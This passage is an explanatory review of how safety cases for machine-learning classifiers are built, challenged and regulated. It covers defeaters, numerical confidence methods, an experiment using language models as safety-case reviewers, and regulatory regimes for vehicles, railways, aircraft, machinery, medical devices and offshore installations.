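Most of the empirical research consists of surveys and interviews, partly because companies keep real safety cases confidential. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. Nine had worked on them in the car industry, a category that includes autonomous vehicles, but the interviews weren't specifically about machine learning. They compare their study with five earlier surveys, which had between 9 and 52 participants.

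| Answer | Participants (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Had used independent or peer review to gain confidence in a case | 19 |
| Said that assessing confidence had helped their projects | 17 |
| Had used defeaters | 12 |
| Prepared cases to comply with a standard, regulation or contract | 12 |
| Had used checklists | 9 |
| Had used the results to support a decision to deploy a system | 6 |
| Had used a numerical method on a real system | 2 |

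Only six of the 19 participants described using the results to help decide whether to deploy a system, which is the decision a safety case is supposed to inform. Fourteen used the results to communicate with managers and other interested parties. One participant thought that engineers rely too much on peer review, the only method that all 19 had used.

Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional contacts, so people who value safety cases are probably over-represented. The sample is also small. Even if it had been random, finding 12 users of defeaters would be consistent with a rate of anywhere from about 38% to 84% among all practitioners. The favourable answers are opinions about past projects, and the researchers did not compare those projects with any that had no assessment.

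### Searching for defeaters

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to give it too much weight. It is a particular danger in a safety case, because an author who starts from the goal "the train is acceptably safe" will naturally collect evidence that it is. The usual remedy is to search deliberately for defeaters. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* distinguishes three kinds:

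- A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim can't be true. For the chemical train, it might be a record of the classifier missing three of ten obstacles in fog.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for instance because nobody knows how staff chose the test encounters.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but challenges the conclusion. The classifier may have passed every test only because the tests left out an important condition.

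Suppose the claim is that the train's classifier misses at most one obstacle in 10,000 encounters, and the evidence is a test of 30,000 staged encounters without a miss. A track worker objects that the staged encounters all took place in daylight, whereas a fifth of the encounters on the line happen after dark. This objection is an undercutting defeater. The test didn't cover encounters after dark, so the true miss rate could be as high as 20%.

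The engineers could resolve the defeater by staging another 7,500 encounters at night, so that the test matches the operational profile. If the classifier detects every obstacle, they record the defeater, the new results and why the results resolve it. If it misses any, the defeater remains unresolved, and they have to improve the network or restrict the train to daylight. Just adding a sentence about the cameras' good performance in low light would not resolve it.

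Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires this search as part of the assessment. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) evaluates an argument from three perspectives instead of relying on a single measure. The positive perspective covers whether the argument is logically sound, and the negative one covers the search for defeaters. The third covers the remaining doubts, which the developers may accept only after showing that the risk from them is negligible. The aim is an "indefeasible" case, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. This is a demanding standard for a classifier, since an object it has not encountered before, such as a mattress on the track, may provide such information.

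Assurance 2.0 also separates the claims that support a conclusion from sideclaims, which are the conditions under which the reasoning holds. In the train example, "the classifier passed 30,000 tests" is a supporting claim and "the tests represent encounters on the line" is a sideclaim. The track worker's objection shows why the sideclaim should have its own box in the diagram.

One of Diemert and colleagues' participants gave the most striking report in favour of defeaters. This person's team had written a safety case for each release of its product, and then tried for the first time to doubt its own argument. The team found about 25 problems it had never noticed, about 12 of which were hard to fix. But there was no comparison group, so a second ordinary review by fresh readers might have found many of them too.

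Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by planting a flaw in a published case such as SMIRK's, then randomly assigning reviewers to search for defeaters or to review the case in the ordinary way. If 70% of the first group and 50% of the second would find the flaw, the experiment would need about 93 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot of specialists, but planting several flaws in each case would reduce the number needed.

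Practitioners also told Diemert and colleagues that they don't know when to stop looking for defeaters. One proposed measure of progress, the "Baconian probability", counts how many of the identified defeaters the developers have resolved, such as 23 out of 25, so it isn't a probability in the usual sense. It gives a trivial doubt as much weight as a fatal one, and a team can improve its score by inventing doubts that are easy to answer. It also leaves out any defeater that nobody thought of, which might have been the most important one in the Nimrod safety case. Chen and colleagues, who base their template for self-driving cars on Assurance 2.0, list the practical handling of defeaters and confirmation bias among its remaining limitations.

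### Putting a number on confidence

Suppose the argument for the train depends on five premises: that the test encounters were representative, that the labels were correct, that the encounter rate is right, that the railway installed the same network it tested, and that the camera works as it did in the tests. If an assessor believes each with probability 0.95, and they are independent, the probability that all five are true is

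$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

If the five premises may depend on one another, the doubts can at worst add up, so the probability that all of them hold is at least $1 - 5 \times 0.05 = 0.75$. It can't exceed 0.95, because the whole argument is no more certain than any one premise. With 50 independent premises, the probability falls to 0.08, and each premise would need a probability of about 0.999 to bring it back to 0.95.

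This confidence is somebody's degree of belief in the argument, unlike the 95% confidence in a miss rate that comes from a test, but it still affects the risk. Suppose the classifier may miss one obstacle in 100 if any premise is false. The 23% chance of a false premise then contributes $0.23 \times 0.01 = 0.0023$ to the expected miss rate, which is 23 times the limit of $10^{-4}$. Even if an assessor were 99% sure of the whole argument, the remaining 1% would contribute $10^{-4}$, the entire limit. A railway therefore can't ignore doubts about the argument just because they are hard to measure.

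Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in an argument, working from the bottom to the top. In the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) found that such methods can give implausible results. They examined 12 proposals and got these results by altering the proposers' own examples, as Rushby (2017) summarises. They also found that proponents seldom tested their methods with controlled experiments or historical studies, and usually offered one example that gave a plausible answer. They concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

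Bloomfield and Rushby reply directly in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). They previously recommended both the product rule and the sum of doubts, but no longer do so for general use, because the results are always very low near the top of a large argument and hardly depend on the argument's content. For example, if an assessor has 0.9 confidence in each of two different checks for the same fault, the product rule gives 0.81, although a second check ought to increase confidence. Treating the checks as alternatives gives $1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.99$ if they fail independently. Independence is as important here as it was for the train's camera and radar.

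In their new method, the formula therefore depends on why a claim has several subclaims. For instance, the subclaims may cover different circumstances or examine the same circumstances in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't affect this method. This addresses the implausible results in those examples but not the request for validation, since a method can avoid all the known counterexamples and still give wrong answers about real systems. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Bloomfield and Rushby apply the calculation only after checking the logic and looking for defeaters, and recommend it as an additional tool for weighing the cost of more evidence against the confidence it would bring.

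They also use Good's measure, the logarithm of a ratio, to judge whether evidence discriminates between a true claim and a false one:

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}.$$

Suppose the train's classifier misses either one obstacle in 100,000 or one in 10,000. As calculated earlier, the chance of it getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss is 74% in the first case and 5% in the second. The ratio of these chances is about 15, so an assessor who started out thinking the two cases equally likely would be 94% sure of the lower miss rate after seeing such a record. A certificate that the developers attended a training course is about equally likely in both cases, so its ratio is close to 1 and it should hardly change the assessor's confidence.

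*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) separates disbelief from ignorance by expressing confidence in each claim as three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For example, with eight favourable observations and no unfavourable ones, its usual formula gives a belief of 0.8, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.2. The paper then assigns a rule to every link in a GSN diagram, so that software can calculate the confidence in the top goal.

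In Herd and colleagues' worked example, full belief in all the evidence gives a belief of 0.86 in the top goal. More realistic evidence gives 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. The first result is below 1 because they chose a belief of 0.95 for each reasoning step. With 0.99 instead, it would be about 0.97. One goal in the example has no evidence at all, but this does not lower the result because they treat the goal as redundant support for a claim that has another source. If the goal were necessary, the result would be far too optimistic.

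Herd and colleagues leave open how people should choose such numbers, and acknowledge that evidence is often not independent, for example when several measures use the same dataset. This is a serious problem for an image classifier, because one set of wrong labels can affect every test result in its safety case. Their paper doesn't discuss Graydon and Holloway's critique, so it is only an indirect reply. But it makes the calculation easier to inspect, and engineers could use it to see which link affects the result most.

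Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of numerical methods and one had a positive opinion. Some feared that managers would trust a number with no sound basis. Others asked what anyone should do with a result of 0.82, or how they would justify it to a regulator. Numerical methods can also take considerable work. One published method needs four numbers for each item at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above, or between 1,500 and 2,000 numbers for a case with 500 elements.

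Both verbal and numerical estimates of probability can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" in different ways, and that NASA's managers relied on unrealistic numerical estimates before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. For the train, these calculations are most defensible when used to compare versions of the same argument. If confidence falls sharply when the assessor becomes slightly less sure that the tests were representative, the railway needs more evidence on that point, even if nobody believes the final figure.

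### Language models as authors and reviewers

Safety cases can be too long for people to review thoroughly. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues mention in *LLMs as Judges* (2025) that a case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who struggle to find the argument in such a case may mainly check its presentation. Other researchers had already used language models to draft safety cases and generate defeaters, so Yu and colleagues tested whether the models could also review the cases.

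Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and used them to write instructions for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models reviewed several cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, and the researchers assessed how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real problems, but they also invented things and made comments too general to help the cases' authors. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still have to refine the reviews. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

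These three measures don't show how far a railway could rely on a model, because a review can be coherent and informative and still miss a fatal flaw. The railway would also need to know what share of the flaws found by experts the model finds, and how many sound claims it wrongly flags. Suppose a case has 500 claims, of which 10 are flawed, and a model flags 80% of the flawed claims and 10% of the others. It then flags 57 claims, of which only 8 are flawed. Engineers might accept 49 false alarms in order to find eight real problems, but they couldn't treat the other 443 claims as checked, because two of them are flawed.

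Vague objections are a particular problem in a search for defeaters because engineers can't act on them. An objection such as "There may be a factor that nobody has considered" applies to every safety case. Engineers can check a specific objection, such as "The tests never include a frozen camera image", the same day.

Drafting with a model carries a different risk, that the railway's staff never think about the hazards themselves. A model can quickly produce hundreds of pages in the right format, the kind of paperwork that Haddon-Cave criticised. Using a model to raise doubts leaves more of the thinking to the engineers, who have to answer them. But if the same model also wrote the argument, it may overlook the same hazard twice, so the railway still needs reviewers who know the line.

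## What regulators and standards accept as evidence

Regulators increasingly require a safety case before anyone can sell a self-driving vehicle, but they let the safety case's author decide how many misses are acceptable. When the law does set a failure rate, it applies to a whole vehicle or a whole function, so developers have to work out the classifier's share themselves, as in the chemical train example.

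### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments coordinate vehicle rules, adopted two regulations on automated driving systems. They cover the same subject matter under different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and other members recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

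Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft of the global regulation, describes the safety case as central to the regulation. The manufacturer must show through claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. This includes defining safety objectives, identifying and mitigating hazards, and validating the system for its intended scope. The manufacturer must also describe the operational design domain, including types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and real roads, and the authorities can ask for more tests if they doubt it. Auditors also examine the manufacturer's safety management system, which is how it organises safety work during development and after the vehicles are in use.

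The draft contains no quantitative performance requirement. Its closest requirement for perception is that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task, which applies equally to a network that misses one pedestrian in 100 and to one that misses one in a million. Overall, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026). A June proposal to amend the global regulation would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They would also have to describe how the system responds to failures, for instance through redundancy or diverse systems. A description of two diverse channels doesn't show how often they miss the same obstacle, so an assessor would still have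 to ask for that figure.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) both reported that the rules would take effect in about a month. But a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still lists Regulation No. 185 as a draft. The regulation counts as adopted, and enters into force, unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months, so the likely date is about 30 January 2027. The notice is the better authority because it starts the six-month period. The global regulation has no such date because, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, it reaches national law only through each country's own process. Sidley expect that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

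Detailed guidance will probably arrive after Regulation No. 185 does. The drafters revised their guidance document in September 2026 and plan to submit it for possible adoption in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). A European Commission paper of 2 October names generating evidence for safety cases as one of the items that need further consideration (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The first applicants may therefore have to agree with their approval authority on what evidence is enough. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology.

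### Road approval in the EU and Britain

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The definition covers only risks to the vehicle's occupants and other road users, so it would exclude a tanker spill that only polluted a river. The regulation's definition of operational safety applies directly to classifiers, since it includes hazards from missed and false detections, and from fog, rain, shadows and sunlight, even when no part has failed.

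The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria. Annex II gives an indicative figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation for the whole vehicle, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. A national approval authority, or a technical service working for it, then assesses the documents and tests. In 2026 the European Commission added separate specifications for automated valet parking, which also require assessment by an approval authority or its technical service.

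In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue a Statement of Safety Principles, which was still a draft in late 2026. Under the Act, the principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads in Great Britain to be safer with these vehicles than without them. The first aim is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes drivers who are drunk or asleep. Neither aim specifies a miss rate. Gardner expects Britain to follow the UN rules on technical requirements while keeping its own system of authorisation, licensing and monitoring.

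### Voluntary standards for road vehicles

Engineers can use several standards to fill in what the law leaves open. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronics in cars, covers hazards from faults, such as a broken wire or a programming error. A classifier can miss a pedestrian in the rain without such a fault, and ISO 21448 (2022) covers these cases. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Testing aims to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, such as a mattress on the road that the developers had not anticipated. Developers choose an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and derive a validation target from it, such as a number of hours to drive without a dangerous failure.

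ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to machine learning. It covers dataset management, as well as safety requirements and an assurance argument for the learned component, so it overlaps a good deal with AMLAS. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a provisional form that ISO has to review after three years.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) considers ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for vehicles at the higher levels of automation and uses UL 4600, an American standard built around a safety case. UL 4600 lists topics that the case must address and pitfalls to consider. It calls for independent assessment and for developers to define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds in service. It sets no pass mark for these indicators. For the train, one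 could be the number of obstacles that the radar reports and the classifier doesn't.

### Railways and aircraft

European railway law comes closer to a numerical limit. The EU's common safety method for evaluating railway risks (Regulation 402/2013, amended in 2015) includes design targets for failures of a technical function. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that kills a very small number of people, the railway need not reduce the risk further once the failure rate is at most $10^{-7}$ per operating hour. For accidents with many victims and multiple deaths, the figure is $10^{-9}$. An independent assessment body checks how the railway applied the method.

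The chemical train's tolerable rate matches the first figure. But a derailment that released a toxic cloud over a town would fall under the second. If the assessors treated a miss as a failure of the obstacle detection function, the limit for a classifier without a radar would be

$$p \le \frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-3}} = 10^{-6}.$$

A test would then need about three million encounters without a miss, and the fleet of 100 trains would take 6,000 years to have that many. Under the method, engineers calculate the rate of random breakdowns but control design errors through the quality of their development process. A network's misses are more like design errors, so a railway might satisfy the law with evidence about the development process and never measure $p$.

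Aviation regulators have described in more detail the process evidence they expect for networks. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules on the trustworthiness of AI. EASA distinguishes three levels of AI system. A Level 1 system assists a person, for example a camera that warns the crew about a "No Entry" sign. At Level 2 people and the system work as a team, and at Level 3 the system acts largely on its own. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA publishes concept papers before it writes rules. Issue 02 (2024) also covered only Levels 1 and 2, and EASA published a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026.

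EASA mainly demands "learning assurance", which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in how a network learns. The applicant defines requirements, manages the data, trains the network and verifies it. They then install it on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because rounding or compression may have changed its behaviour. An industry standard for this process, ED-324/ARP6983, was still a draft when EASA published its proposal.

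Issue 02 also asks for a quantified bound on generalisation, which is how much worse the network may do on new images than on the ones used to develop or evaluate it. A general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives such a bound for $n$ independent test images. With 95% confidence, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 images, the bound's margin is about 1.2 percentage points. That is useful for a network with an error rate of 5%, but far too coarse for a limit of one in 10,000. Reducing the margin to $10^{-4}$ takes 150 million images, whereas 30,000 independent encounters without a miss are enough to support that limit. An applicant can therefore state a valid bound from which the assessor learns almost nothing about rare misses.

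### Machinery, the AI Act and medical software

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", such as a camera system that stops a saw when a hand comes near. Manufacturers of many other machines can do the assessment themselves. It is debatable whether the quoted phrase covers a network whose weights the developer froze before delivery, because that network does not change in use.

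The EU's AI Act lists duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, technical documentation, human oversight, and data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. Providers must declare a system's accuracy, but the Act sets no minimum. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. For cars, trains and aircraft, lawmakers must instead take the Act's requirements into account in each industry's rules, which is one reason for EASA's proposal.

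The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed approach to updates. A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply again. Since a 2022 change in the law, the manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its original application. In its December 2024 guidance, FDA asks for three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for data, retraining, testing and release, and an assessment of the risks. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application.

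How strict such a plan is depends on its acceptance test. If the plan for a breast-screening classifier had allowed any update that raised its AUC, the newer version of Transpara would have passed in the Norwegian data, even though it no longer gave the highest risk score to 35 cancers that the older version had scored that high. A better plan would also limit the number of cases that the old version caught and the new one misses.

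### A regime that counts environmental harm

Britain's offshore oil and gas industry has required safety cases since the Piper Alpha disaster, and regulations in 2015 extended them to cover environmental risks. An operator can't run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The operator must also identify "safety and environmental-critical elements", whose failure could contribute substantially to a major accident, and have an independent, competent person verify them. The definition explicitly includes computer programs, so a classifier that watches camera images for escaping gas could need its own performance standard and independent verification.

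Under the environmental criterion, serious pollution counts as a major accident only if it results from an event, such as a fire, an explosion or a release, that also threatens people or the installation. A slow leak that endangers nobody may fall outside the definition, even if a lot of oil reaches the sea. Other pollution laws apply, but they don't require the operator to argue in advance that its camera system would detect the leak.

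### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Safety case required | Evidence named | Failure rate | Who checks | Effect of an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules on automated driving | Yes | Simulation, track and road tests, audits, monitoring | None | Approval authority, or as national law provides | Case must remain valid; thresholds still under discussion |
| EU rules for automated vehicles | Similar documentation | Scenarios, tests, safety concept, data from use | Indicative $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour for the vehicle | Approval authority or technical service | Manufacturer tracks approved software by an identification number |
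| UL 4600 | Yes | Argument, evidence, performance indicators | None | Independent assessor | Review of the affected claims |
| EU railway method | Demonstration of safety | Hazard analysis, accepted practice, comparison or calculation | $10^{-7}$ or $10^{-9}$ per hour for a function | Independent assessment body | Full method if the change is significant |
| EASA's proposal | No | Learning assurance, safety assessment | Depends on severity | EASA | Depends on the class of change |
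| EU Machinery Regulation | No | Risk assessment, technical file | None | Outside body for self-evolving safety functions | New assessment after a substantial modification |
| EU AI Act | No | Risk management, data records, declared accuracy | None | Provider or outside body | New assessment, unless planned in advance |
| FDA | Not generally | Performance tests, clinical data where needed | None in general | FDA | New application, unless the plan covers it |
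| British offshore rules | Yes | Hazard assessment, verified critical elements | None | Regulator and independent verifier | Revised case after a material change |

The entry on UN updates is based on a May 2026 work list (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), which lists "system updates and thresholds" as still to be addressed. This may be the most expensive gap in the rules for a developer who retrains a network every few months.

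### Detailed rules or general goals

A prescriptive rule for perception might require a car to detect 50 pedestrians in 50 prescribed track tests, whereas a goal-based rule requires the car to be free from unreasonable risk and leaves the manufacturer to show that it is. The UN rules are mostly goal-based. They rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, as Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 (minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026)).

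In its *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), HORIBA MIRA explains that it advised against prescriptive approval for low-speed automated vehicles because the technology was changing fast and there was no standard method for assuring its safety. It recommended that manufacturers submit safety case reports instead. This goal-based approach also suits a treaty whose members approve vehicles in different ways.

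Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, accepts the idea of a safety case but objects to leaving the standard so open. It told NHTSA that a comparison with a hypothetical careful driver is not enough without objective criteria, because manufacturers would not know what to certify and the agency would not know what to check. Without independent review, the manufacturer alone would decide whether its car was safe enough. This danger is greater in the United States than in Europe because no American authority approves a car before sale. Sidley points out that American law also requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires only "no unreasonable risk".

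In a survey that Consumer Reports cites, 79% of American adults supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect other vehicles, people and objects as well as a human driver would. Such a test would be cheap and would expose a very bad system. But a network that misses one pedestrian in 100 has a 60% chance of detecting all 50 pedestrians in a test. And if the test never changes, developers will tune their networks to pass it.

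Audits have the opposite weakness, because an auditor can examine everything on paper and never see the car drive. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) argued that an audit isn't enough to show that a vehicle will obey another country's traffic rules. It wants authorities to test vehicles in real driving there, and to check physically that they recognise a border crossing. This seems right for anything an official can observe in a few hours, such as whether the car reads foreign signs at all, but a test that short can't establish how often the car misreads them.

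A regulator can leave the choice of methods open and still prescribe what a safety case must report, though much of the dispute treats these as one decision. It could require every manufacturer to state the largest miss rate its safety case allows, the tolerable rate of harm on which that limit is based, the number of independent encounters tested, and who chose them. Manufacturers would remain free to use radar, proofs or simulators. An official comparing two applications would then see at once if one rested on 300 encounters and the other on 30,000. Some governments may go further on their own. In January 2026, at a session of the working party that prepared the UN rules, China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft UN rules but with additional and more detailed provisions, according to minutes that GlobalAutoRegs also reproduces.

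### Monitoring after approval

Regulators have a practical reason to keep collecting evidence after approval, which is that collecting enough beforehand could take too long. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle causes fewer than $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, a manufacturer needs about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each running 3,000 hours a year, would take ten years. The European Commission says it requires documents and data from use as well as tests because these systems are complex. Software updates are another reason to keep collecting evidence, because a safety argument that was sound at approval may not hold for the updated software.

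Eriksson argued in November 2026 that European approval does not resolve the uncertainty about these vehicles and moves testing onto public roads. The arithmetic supports the first claim. Nobody can have confirmed the indicative figure directly for a new vehicle, so approval has to rest on indirect evidence and judgement. Whether the second claim is true depends on how quickly the authorities would discover that an approved vehicle was too dangerous, and what they would do then.

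Suppose the true rate is ten times the limit, or $10^{-6}$ deaths per hour. The same fleet would cause an average of three deaths a year, with an 80% chance of at least two in the first year. A fleet exactly at the limit has less than a 4% chance of two or more, so the authorities would probably have good statistical evidence of the problem within a year. Monitoring can show that a vehicle is unsafe much faster than it can show that one is safe, but the evidence comes from deaths on the road. If regulators start with a small fleet on easy roads, fewer people are at risk, but evidence accumulates more slowly and is less informative about difficult roads.

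Reports of less serious events can give earlier warning. Consumer Reports says the draft UN rules require manufacturers to notify the authorities promptly of critical occurrences, report significant ones within a short time, and report broader trends periodically. In the United States, a Federal Register notice sets out amended reporting duties, under which reports of the most severe crashes are due within five days and reports of less severe ones monthly. Consumer Reports wants reports to include the distance driven with the system engaged and whether the car had left its operational design domain. Without the distance, an authority can't turn a count of crashes into a rate, as with Tesla's crashes in fog.

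Under guidance proposed in May 2026 and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), manufacturers would analyse every reported occurrence, but the analysis need not lead to a corrective action. They could also close an occurrence without carrying out every action they had identified. This is reasonable for trivial events, since each software change brings its own risks, but it is less reassuring when a classifier has missed a pedestrian who happened to step back in time. The vehicle may not even record such an event, because its data show an empty road if no other sensor detected the pedestrian.
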